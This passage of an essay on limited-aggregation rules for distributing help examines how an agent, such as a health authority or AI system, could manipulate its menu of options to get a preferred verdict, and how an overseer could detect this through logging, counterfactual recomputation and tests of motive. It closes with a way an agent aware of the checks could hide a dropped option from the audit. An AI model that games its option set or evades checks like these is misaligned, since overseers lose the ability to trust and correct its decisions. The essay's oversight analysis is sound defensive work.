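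But this version lets tiny gains below the minimum outweigh enormous losses above it. Mann criticises measuring from the best outcome with a case in which the agent can either raise one patient from 9.99999 to 10 or keep a million others at 100 instead of 90. With the minimum at 50, this version requires the agent to help the patient. It also doesn't stop many small claims below the minimum from outweighing one person's much larger claim. If gains below the minimum have equal weight, raising 51 people from 49 to 50 outweighs saving a life.

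### Leximin and adding everything up

Leximin also favours the patient's gain of 0.00001 in that case, and would do so however well off the worst-off person is. If the patient were at 60, the rule with a minimum of 50 would protect the million, but leximin would still favour the patient. Nebel and Stefansson write in *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution* that most theorists of distribution consider leximin implausibly extreme.

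But leximin is very hard to manipulate. The agent needs only people's levels under each option, so it has no baseline to choose and no claims to divide. In the disaster case, the worst-off person is at 99 under the rescue and at 0 under both alternatives, so adding or removing the disaster doesn't change what leximin requires. In {A, B, C}, leximin requires the agent to save the life, and the agent can't escape that duty by developing a way to prevent injuries or dropping the headache remedy. This may appeal to someone who fears that an agent will invent reasons to abandon the people in most danger.

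Adding up all claims without limit is equally stable. The choice of baseline doesn't matter, because changing it subtracts the same amount from every option's total. In Mann's case with the slight improvement, the agent protects the million, as almost everyone would want. But it also cures the million headaches and lets the patient die, whether or not a disaster is among the options. Giving extra weight to the badly off makes little difference. With square-root weighting, it takes 200 headaches to outweigh a life on this scale, compared with 101 when all gains count equally. A steeper weighting would raise the number, but enough headaches would always outweigh a life.

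Fleurbaey and colleagues prove that the difficulty is general. To illustrate the proof, they start with 100 people at 0 and 400 at 200. Suppose it is always an improvement to raise one very badly off person by 3, even if this lowers every well-off person by 1, however many of them there are. After a hundred such improvements, 100 people are at 3 and 400 are at 100. The population can be divided into 100 identical groups of five, each of which began with one person at 0 and four at 200 and ended with one at 3 and four at 100. If four gains of 100 outweigh one loss of 3, every group was better off at the start. The ranking is then circular, unless combining identical groups can reverse the judgement about each of them.

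Leximin avoids the contradiction because it doesn't let four gains of 100 outweigh a loss of 3 to the worst-off person. Adding everything up avoids it because the number of well-off people can then matter. The rule with a fixed minimum avoids it by not counting the four gains when they go to people above that minimum.

Fleurbaey and colleagues also describe a ranking that can favour one option for each group separately and the other for the groups combined. It multiplies the highest level in a population by 1, the next by 2, the next by 4 and so on, which gives the worst-off person more weight than everyone else combined. In a town of two people, levels of 3 and 10 score 16, while levels of 5 and 5 score 15, so the ranking favours the unequal option. For two such towns together, the equal option scores higher, by 75 to 66. The ranking does not depend on the menu, but an authority that follows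 it could change what it is required to do by choosing whether to decide for the towns separately or together.

One response is to give up contraction consistency, which would allow an option to stop being permissible when other options are removed. Two of the three authors accept the condition, but the third rejects it, partly because respectable theories violate it, such as the view that an agent may choose any option that is at least as good as the average. That is a fair reason not to treat contraction consistency as a requirement of rationality. But an agent that followed this view could make a mediocre option permissible by adding several terrible ones to lower the average, so the example should do little to reassure an overseer.

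### Letting one strong claim override the total

Rüger's own proposal, Aggregation with Constraints, still compares people's claims. If one person has much more at stake than anyone whose interests conflict with theirs, the agent helps that person. Otherwise it brings about the best outcome, counting every claim, however small.

Several earlier manipulations fail because the agent counts either all the claims or none of them. In Tomlin's case, adding 300 headaches to each side gives totals of 130 and 150, so the agent still prevents the injuries. A dying person joining a group no longer causes a lifeboat crew to abandon that group. In the choice between 1,000 injuries and 999 injuries plus a million headache cures, adding an unused rescue doesn't exclude the headaches.

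Rüger's original statement of the rule has an obvious gap when there are three options. Suppose the agent must save a dying patient rather than cure a million headaches, and it then gains the ability to save a different dying patient instead. Neither patient now has much more at stake than everyone they compete with, so the agent adds up all the claims and cures the headaches. Rüger discusses a case of this kind and suggests first removing every option that contains no claim close enough to the strongest one available, which rules out curing the headaches. But the agent can still move from preventing injuries to curing headaches by dropping A from {A, B, C}.

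The agent can also get around the rule more easily, by adding the prevention of one serious injury to the headache programme. The dying person now competes with someone who has a fairly strong claim, so all the headaches count, and the headache programme wins by 100,010 to 100. It would still win, by 100,010 to 1,100, if the agent added the prevention of a hundred such injuries to the life-saving programme. Under Voorhoeve's rule, adding the one injury to the headache programme would not make the headaches relevant to the death.

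Rüger accepts results of this form. The dying person was protected because nobody on the other side had nearly as much at stake, and once the injury is added, somebody does. That explains why the injury should count, but it is a poor reason for counting the headaches too. The injury alone would not outweigh the death, and nearly all the weight against the death comes from the headaches. The rule is better suited to an agent that cannot choose which treatments go into the same programme.

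### One reference menu for every decision

A rule can also become stable if the agent judges claims by a fixed reference menu and ignores what happens to be available. Fleurbaey and colleagues describe a rule under which the agent minimises the largest complaint, where a person's complaint is the gap between their level and the best level they could have on the actual menu. One of their examples has these options:

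| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Q | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Without R, the largest complaint is 2 under P and 1 under Q, so the agent chooses Q. If R is available, person 3 could be at 9, so their complaint is 5 under P and 6 under Q, and P ranks above Q. If the agent always measured complaints from the best levels on the full menu of three, P would always rank above Q, and removing R could not change their order. But when R is impossible, choosing P over Q would make person 2 lose 2 so that person 3 could gain 1, because the agent would still be measuring person 3's complaint from a level they cannot reach.

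Under Global ARC, a fixed reference menu sets a fixed threshold. If the strongest claim on it is to avoid death, every claim of at least 0.5 counts in every decision. Injuries then count but headaches don't, and dropping a rescue from the actual menu doesn't change which claims count. If the reference menu contained nothing worse than a serious injury, the threshold would be 0.05. Headaches would then count even against a death and would outweigh it by 100,000 to 100. So whoever writes the reference menu decides how much protection the rule gives. Someone also has to decide how to handle new kinds of options, and an agent that could revise the reference menu could manipulate the rule again.

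### What a stable ranking cannot prevent

The value of stability depends on how much control the agent has over its options. If someone else sets the options, Maximin Partial Justification fits more of the common judgements about particular cases than any fixed ranking can, and its dependence on which options are available may do little harm. The Threshold Approach is more attractive for an agent that can drop treatments but has little influence over how much each one helps a patient. If the agent can also vary doses or threaten worse outcomes, a rule based on levels is safer. Someone who doubts the intuition about headaches and lives has little reason to accept the complications of any rule designed to preserve it.

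Even a perfectly stable ranking applies only to the options that remain. Contraction consistency protects an option when others disappear, but not when the option itself does. An agent can therefore reach any result it wants by getting rid of everything ranked above it:

| Rule | Ranking, best first | What the agent must lose before it can cure the headaches |
|---|---|---|
| Global ARC | No fixed ranking | A |
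| Aggregation with Constraints, as repaired | No fixed ranking | A |
| Threshold Approach | B, A, C | A and B |
| Leximin | A, B, C | A and B |
| Full adding-up | C, B, A | Nothing |

A stable ranking takes away the agent's best excuse. Under Global ARC, a health authority that let a life-saving treatment lapse can truthfully say it was not going to fund it. Under the Threshold Approach, losing that treatment makes no difference while the authority can still prevent the injuries. To change its choice, the authority has to lose the option it was required to fund, so an overseer who knows the ranking knows which option to watch.

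The motive that came from the rule itself also disappears, because an authority that cares only about following a fixed ranking will choose the best available option anyway and so never expects a better result from dropping one. But an authority with an outside goal still has its motive. If it wants to fund the headache remedy, it can cancel both other programmes, or commission no research into fatal diseases or serious injuries and report that it found only headache treatments. The Threshold Approach would then permit it to fund the remedy, and leximin would require this if the only alternative were to help nobody. To catch this manipulation, an overseer would need some control over how the authority finds its options and what it does with them before it chooses.

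## Controlling how options are made and testing the agent

If the rule stays menu-dependent, an overseer can try to limit what the agent does to its menu. Someone other than the agent can write or complete the list of options, or fix people's claims before the agent creates any options. The overseer can also require the agent to keep counting options it has dropped, or to apply the rule to each change it makes to its menu. All of these measures leave gaps, so the overseer also needs a way to check decisions afterwards. In most of the examples below, a health authority follows Global ARC and can save one life (A), prevent a hundred serious injuries (B) or cure a million headaches (C). These examples use the original claim strengths and a threshold of 0.005.

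### Letting someone else write the menu

If an outside team lists the authority's options, the authority can no longer leave out the life-saving treatment. But the team gains that power, and if it wants the headache remedy funded, it can list only B and C. Letting the team add options but never remove them would be safer. An added option can still change the verdict, though, even if the authority has no intention of choosing it.

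*Abstract Argumentation and the Rational Man* (Kampik and Nieves, 2019) describes an adviser who changes a software agent's conclusion by suggesting a new argument. The agent decides which arguments to accept by looking at which ones attack which others. It has two arguments, a and b, and a attacks b, so it accepts a. The adviser suggests a third argument, c, which attacks a, and points out that b attacks c. The attacks now form a cycle, and under many standard methods the agent accepts nothing. It has given up a because of c, which it doesn't accept, although the relation between a and b hasn't changed.

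Kampik and Nieves trace the problem to cycles and prove that many of these methods avoid it if new arguments neither create a cycle nor add chains of attacks that start from one. An overseer could similarly refuse any added option that creates a cycle. But if the authority started with A and C, the overseer would have to refuse B, and a hundred people would suffer serious injuries that most defenders of limited aggregation would want to prevent. The filter would also miss some manipulations. In the choice between preventing 1,000 injuries and preventing 999 while curing a million headaches, adding an unused rescue creates no cycle but reverses Global ARC's verdict.

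The team also has to learn from the authority what it can afford and deliver, so an authority that exaggerates the cost of A can keep A off the list even though someone else writes it.

### Power over the agenda

Social choice theorists, who study how groups combine their members' views, have worked out when control of the agenda gives someone control of the result. In an example from Dietrich (2013), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, the three-member board of a central bank decides each question by majority vote:

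| Question | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will prices rise? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Will GDP grow? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does growth imply rising prices? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The chair believes prices will rise but knows the majority disagrees. The chair therefore takes the first question off the agenda and puts the other two on it. The board answers yes to both, which commits it to the view that prices will rise.

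Someone who controls which comparisons the health authority makes could use the same trick. If they asked only whether B beats A and whether C beats B, the authority would say yes both times. Anyone who assumed its judgements were transitive would then conclude that C beats A, even though the authority would say the opposite if asked directly.

Dietrich proves that a group's rules prevent an agenda setter from ever reversing the group's explicit judgements if and only if the rules meet two conditions, independence and coherence. Independence means that the group's judgement on each proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition. Coherence means that when the agenda grows, the group's old judgements can still stand for at least some views that members might have on the new propositions.

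Judgements that are only implied, like the board's view on prices, are much harder to protect. If an agenda allows more than two consistent sets of answers, the only rules that protect them always follow the same member or always give the same answers. Independence also conflicts with respecting everything the members unanimously agree on, including agreement that is only implied by their answers. Only a dictatorship satisfies both, unless the agenda has at most two issues or its propositions form a chain in which each entails the next, such as "prices will rise by at most 1%", "by at most 2%" and so on.

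Global ARC violates the analogous independence condition for options, because its verdict between B and C depends on whether A is on the menu. Pairwise relevance satisfies the condition, since its verdict between two options depends only on how people fare under those two. But its pairwise verdicts form a cycle, much as the board's three majority answers contradict one another. Dietrich's theorems assume that a group's judgements are always consistent, so they don't cover pairwise relevance. The authority still has to choose an option from the cycle, and that choice again depends on what is on the menu.

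People with an interest in the result can also add or remove options. *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures* (Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton, 2001) studies elections in which candidates decide whether to run. It shows that if a voting procedure is not a dictatorship and always elects a candidate whom all voters rank first, candidates who cannot win can sometimes change the result by entering or withdrawing.

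In an example from Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton's 1998 draft, three voters rank the candidates a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. They first choose between a and b, and the winner then faces c. If all the voters think ahead, b wins, because the first voter sees that a would lose to c and so votes for b. If c withdraws, a beats b by two votes to one. A candidate c who prefers a to b therefore has a reason to leave a race c would lose anyway. *Strategic Candidacy Equilibria for Common Voting Rules* (Lang, Maudet and colleagues, 2025) systematically analyses games in which candidates choose whether to run, for a range of common voting procedures.

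A health authority that takes its options from outside suppliers has the same problem. A company that sells both the life-saving treatment and the headache remedy could withdraw the treatment, and Global ARC would then require the authority to buy the remedy. Letting others supply the options doesn't help if they care which option is chosen.

The conclusion about dictatorship doesn't carry over from elections, because voting procedures use only people's rankings, while an agent weighing claims also knows how well off each person would be. Leximin and unlimited adding both keep the same winner when a losing option is removed, and neither lets one person decide everything.

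Removing an option can also do more harm here than in an election. Voters can still vote after the candidate they supported withdraws, but the dying person has no claim once A is gone. Each candidate also controls only their own candidacy. Dutta and colleagues define stability in terms of losing candidates who leave, and a winner presumably wants to stay. But an authority with an outside goal may want to remove the winner and several other options.

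### Fixing claims before anyone builds options

Another measure is to register people's claims before the agent starts looking for ways to meet them. A hospital could record how well off each person will be without help and would be in full health, and treat the difference as their claim. In Mann's disaster case, the dying patient would have a registered claim of 100 and each headache sufferer a claim of 1. Neither adding an option in which everyone dies nor dividing the rescue into small steps would change these figures. With a threshold of a fifth, the headaches would never count against the patient's life.

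But the register creates a new problem in Mann's case about a tiny improvement. Without help, one patient will be at 9.99999 and a million others at 90. The hospital can either raise the patient to 10 or restore all the others to full health at 100. The patient's registered claim is about 90, and each of the others has a claim of 10, which is too weak to count. The hospital must therefore give the patient a hundred-thousandth of a unit and leave a million people 10 units short of full health. With the register, this verdict follows even if no cure has ever existed, whereas in the original case it depended on a full cure for the patient being among the options.

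The overseer must also decide whether to count claims that nobody can meet. If they count, one person with an incurable fatal disease is enough to stop the authority from ever counting headaches when it chooses between B and C. If a claim counts only when some option would satisfy it, the authority can drop A to remove the claim of the dying person A would help, as it could without a register.

The agent may also influence the entries. If a hospital stops supplying insulin before the registration date, people who had headaches may now have their lives at stake. An independent registrar could use the levels people would have had if the hospital had kept treating them as usual, but would then need to judge what "as usual" means for each patient.

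### Counting options the agent has dropped

An overseer could instead require the authority to judge its remaining options as though the ones it dropped were still available. After letting A lapse, the authority would still have to ignore the headaches when comparing B with C, so it would have to fund B. An authority that cares only about following Global ARC would then gain nothing by dropping A. This requirement works equally well with Maximin Partial Justification. Under the transitive closure rule, the requirement doesn't protect the injured people, because all three options are permissible when A counts and the authority may still choose C.

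It is hard to say for whose sake the authority should do this. Thornley raises a similar question about population ethics in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*. Suppose you can create Amy with a barely good life, at level 1, or Bobby with a wonderful one, at level 100. On some views, you may do either. If you could also create both at level 10, some of these views would forbid you to create Amy alone, although creating both would be wrong too. You could then make it permissible to create Amy alone by removing the forbidden option of creating both. A defender might say that creating Amy alone is wrong for Amy's sake, because she could have been at level 10. Thornley answers that these views require you to create Bobby instead, which is no better for Amy.

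Once A is gone, funding B is no better for the dying person either. It is better for the injured people, but under limited aggregation a hundred injuries don't take priority over a million headaches when no life is at stake. The best argument for counting A anyway is that doing so discourages agents from dropping rescues. But this deterrent leaves the headache sufferers worse off, although they did nothing wrong.

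That is harder to justify when the authority loses an option by accident. Suppose the only factory that makes the life-saving treatment burns down. If A still counts, a million people keep their headaches to discourage something nobody did. If accidental losses don't count, the authority must fund B if it cancelled the contract itself but C if the factory burned down, even though its options and everyone's stakes are the same in both cases.

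Such a difference violates what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that an agent's choice should depend only on what it can still reach. This may be acceptable in a moral rule, but the overseer then has to find out why each option disappeared, and the agent's own actions are often only part of the cause. For example, the factory may have closed because the authority paid its bills late, or a flood may have destroyed stock that the authority stored in a basement.

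Sometimes the dropped option is the one that the rule required. If the authority has only A and C and cancels A, counting A as still available means that it must save a life it can no longer save. It may be fair to say that the authority has put itself in a position where it does wrong whatever it chooses, but that doesn't settle what it should do next. If it ranks the remaining options while still counting A, the headaches have no weight, so curing them is no better than helping nobody. If it counts only the options it still has, it must cure the headaches, which may be what it wanted from the start.

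The second answer seems better, because leaving a million people with headaches wouldn't help the person the authority abandoned. On that answer, though, counting dropped options protects the people B would help, and only while B is available. An authority that drops both A and B can still fund the headache remedy, so the overseer would need some other way to prevent or penalise that.

The overseer also has to decide when a dropped option stops counting. The natural choice is the date the option would have expired anyway, but an authority that can postpone its decision could wait until then.

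### Applying the rule to changes in the menu

The overseer could make the authority apply Global ARC to the cancellation itself, instead of correcting the verdict afterwards. But as the earlier contract example showed, this can require the cancellation it was meant to prevent, because the dying person dies whether the authority goes on to fund B or C.

One repair is to compare everything the authority could still do if it kept A, including saving the life, even if it knows it won't do so. The dying person then has a claim, the headaches don't count, and the best plan is to keep A and fund B. An agent with foresight might object that it is pointless to consider a result it will never choose. The overseer can reasonably reply that the only reason the authority won't choose it is how the authority will decide later.

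But the repair doesn't show that the authority has to keep A. Like the authority that ranked whole plans, it could drop A while intending to fund B, and then switch to the headaches. To prevent this, the overseer would also have to make the authority count dropped options.

It is also hard to decide which acts need judging, because almost anything an authority does affects what it can do later. Closing a warehouse to save rent, for example, may leave it with nowhere to store the life-saving treatment. Somebody also has to list the alternatives to each act. An authority that compares only renewing and cancelling a contract has left out renegotiating the price, so the problem of incomplete menus also arises when judging these acts. The overseer could review only acts that end the authority's ability to save a life. That would keep the work manageable and catch the cancellation, but it would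 miss manipulations that work by adding options.

### Recomputing a recorded decision

Whichever measures the overseer adopts, it can check decisions after the agent has made them. Starting from a record of the menu and of how each person would fare under each option, it works out what the rule would have required after each of these changes:

1. Delete each unchosen option in turn.
2. Restore each option that the agent discarded.
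3. Replace the menu with one that an independent team made without seeing the agent's.
4. Split each bundle into parts that the agent could have chosen separately, and allow every combination it could have afforded.

The overseer should apply the rule to the recorded figures itself rather than ask a language model to decide again, because the order of the options might change the model's answer. The overseer then counts the reversals and notes who would have received help in each case.

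We can apply the test to two decisions, both correct under Global ARC. In the first, the authority funded B with all three options available. In the second, it funded C after letting A lapse. The independent team found B and C, but also a treatment that would save 30 dying people (D).

| Recorded decision | Change | New verdict | Who loses help on the smaller menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| B from {A, B, C} | Delete A | C | 100 people facing injury |
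| B from {A, B, C} | Delete C | B | Nobody |
| C from {B, C} | Delete B | C | Nobody |
| C from {B, C} | Restore A | B | 100 people facing injury |
| C from {B, C} | Use the team's menu, {B, C, D} | D | 30 dying people |
| C from {B, C} | Split B and C into halves | C | Not applicable |

In the last row, the authority could also have prevented 50 injuries and cured 500,000 headaches. That option totals 50,500, compared with 100,000 for C, so the verdict stays the same. Splitting matters more in the earlier hospital example. If the overseer separates the merged wards, the verdict moves from the dying patient and the 100 people facing paraplegia to the people losing limbs and fingers.

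Both decisions produce a reversal that depends on A, but the authority dropped an option only in the second. In the first, the overseer can use the reversal to identify which unused option to protect. The person A would have saved is missing from the last column because they die under both B and C. The overseer should therefore also list everyone who has a claim under the larger menu but not under the smaller one.

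An overseer can also work backwards from an option that it suspects the agent of favouring. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) describes a similar method for formal planning problems. One search looks for the smallest change to a problem after which at least one plan has a given property, and another looks for the smallest change after which every valid plan has it. These searches are often about as computationally complex as finding a plan.

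For a menu, the two searches correspond to making an option permissible and making it required. If the authority follows the transitive closure rule and starts with A and C, adding B makes curing the headaches permissible but not required. Under Global ARC, if the authority starts with all three options, deleting A makes curing the headaches required. A health authority's options are rarely as well defined as those in a formal planning problem, but the search can still show which single changes an overseer should watch for.

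### Telling discovery from manipulation

A reversal often has a harmless explanation. When the independent team finds D, the verdict changes to D because saving 30 people is better than either other option. Even a rule with a fixed ranking would switch to a new option that ranked highest, though the reversal would still be a good reason to ask why the authority missed D.

A new rescue is harder to judge when it changes the verdict without being the best option. Suppose the authority is about to cure the headaches when it learns that it could save a dying person instead. Under Global ARC, it must now prevent the injuries. If the overseer deletes the rescue, the verdict goes back to curing the headaches, whether the authority discovered the rescue or added it just to exclude the headaches. But the verdict is supposed to depend on whether a life is at stake, and an authority that ignored the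 discovery would be breaking the rule.

Several facts about the rescue would help to distinguish the two. An honest authority would probably have found it through a search it had planned before it knew which option was winning. It would be able to carry out the rescue, and it would also report rescues that count against what it wants to fund. The overseer has good reason to be suspicious if an authority finds life-saving treatments only when they exclude a programme it dislikes, and lets them lapse soon afterwards.

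All of this requires a record of what the agent considered. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) reports that people liked being able to check an AI agent's work step by step, but often found its explanations insufficient. One participant complained that the agent did not explain why it had chosen one option over the others, and three wanted to ask follow-up questions. For the test above, the agent would need to log each option when it finds it. If it later drops the option, it would also need to log when and why, and what keeping it would have required.

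The overseer can then check whether the stated reason explains the decision. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (2026) proposes a score for an AI research agent that designs a pipeline and gives reasons for its design. For each reason, the method builds a version of the pipeline that contradicts that reason but keeps the other design choices fixed. The score is the average loss of quality across these versions, with any improvement counted as zero. It measures whether the reasons matter to the design but doesn't assess how good the design is.

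If an agent says that it dropped A because of the price, an overseer could rerun the decision with a much lower price. This is easier with an AI system than with a committee, which would remember the first decision. If the agent still drops A, price was probably not the reason. If it keeps A, price mattered, but the agent may also have cared about what the rule would require afterwards.

To separate these motives, the overseer needs a case in which they lead to different choices. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) show why in *Choosing What to Observe*, which tests AI agents that look up prices. One field on a form identifies which of two tables contains the answer. With two reads left, an agent that plans ahead reads this field first, and so does one that always starts there. With one read left, going straight to a table gives an expected accuracy of 0.75, against 0.50 for reading the field,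 so only the agent that plans ahead switches to a table. All five models tested kept reading the field and made none of the 40 optimal switches. Testing them only with two reads left could not have distinguished them from agents that plan ahead.

The second case for the authority could have 1,000 headaches instead of a million. The headaches would then total 100, against 1,000 for the injuries, so the rule would favour B whether or not the authority kept A. An agent that drops A to save money should drop it in both cases, while an agent that drops A to get the headaches funded has a reason to do so only when there are a million headaches.

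One pair of cases may not be enough evidence. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a method for judging afterwards whether an agent acted intentionally. The method generates batches of scenarios close to what actually happened, and stops when it has enough evidence for a conclusion or reaches a limit the user has set. An overseer could vary the number of headaches, the price of the contract and the date of the decision in the same way.

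A long record of real decisions can also help. Suppose that over several years an authority kept 40 options it did not choose and dropped another 20. If 4 of the 40 would have reversed a verdict if deleted, and 12 of the 20 would have done so if restored, then the dropped options were far more likely to matter than the kept ones. An authority that was only trying to save money might produce the same pattern, because life-saving treatments tend to be expensive and are also the most likely to exclude weaker claims. The overseer should therefore compare options that cost about the same to keep.

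An agent that knows about these checks could keep the contract for A on paper while dismissing the staff who would deliver the treatment. The log would list A as available throughout, and restoring dropped options would not reveal the problem. To catch this, the overseer would occasionally have to test whether the agent could still perform a rescue it did not plan to carry out.
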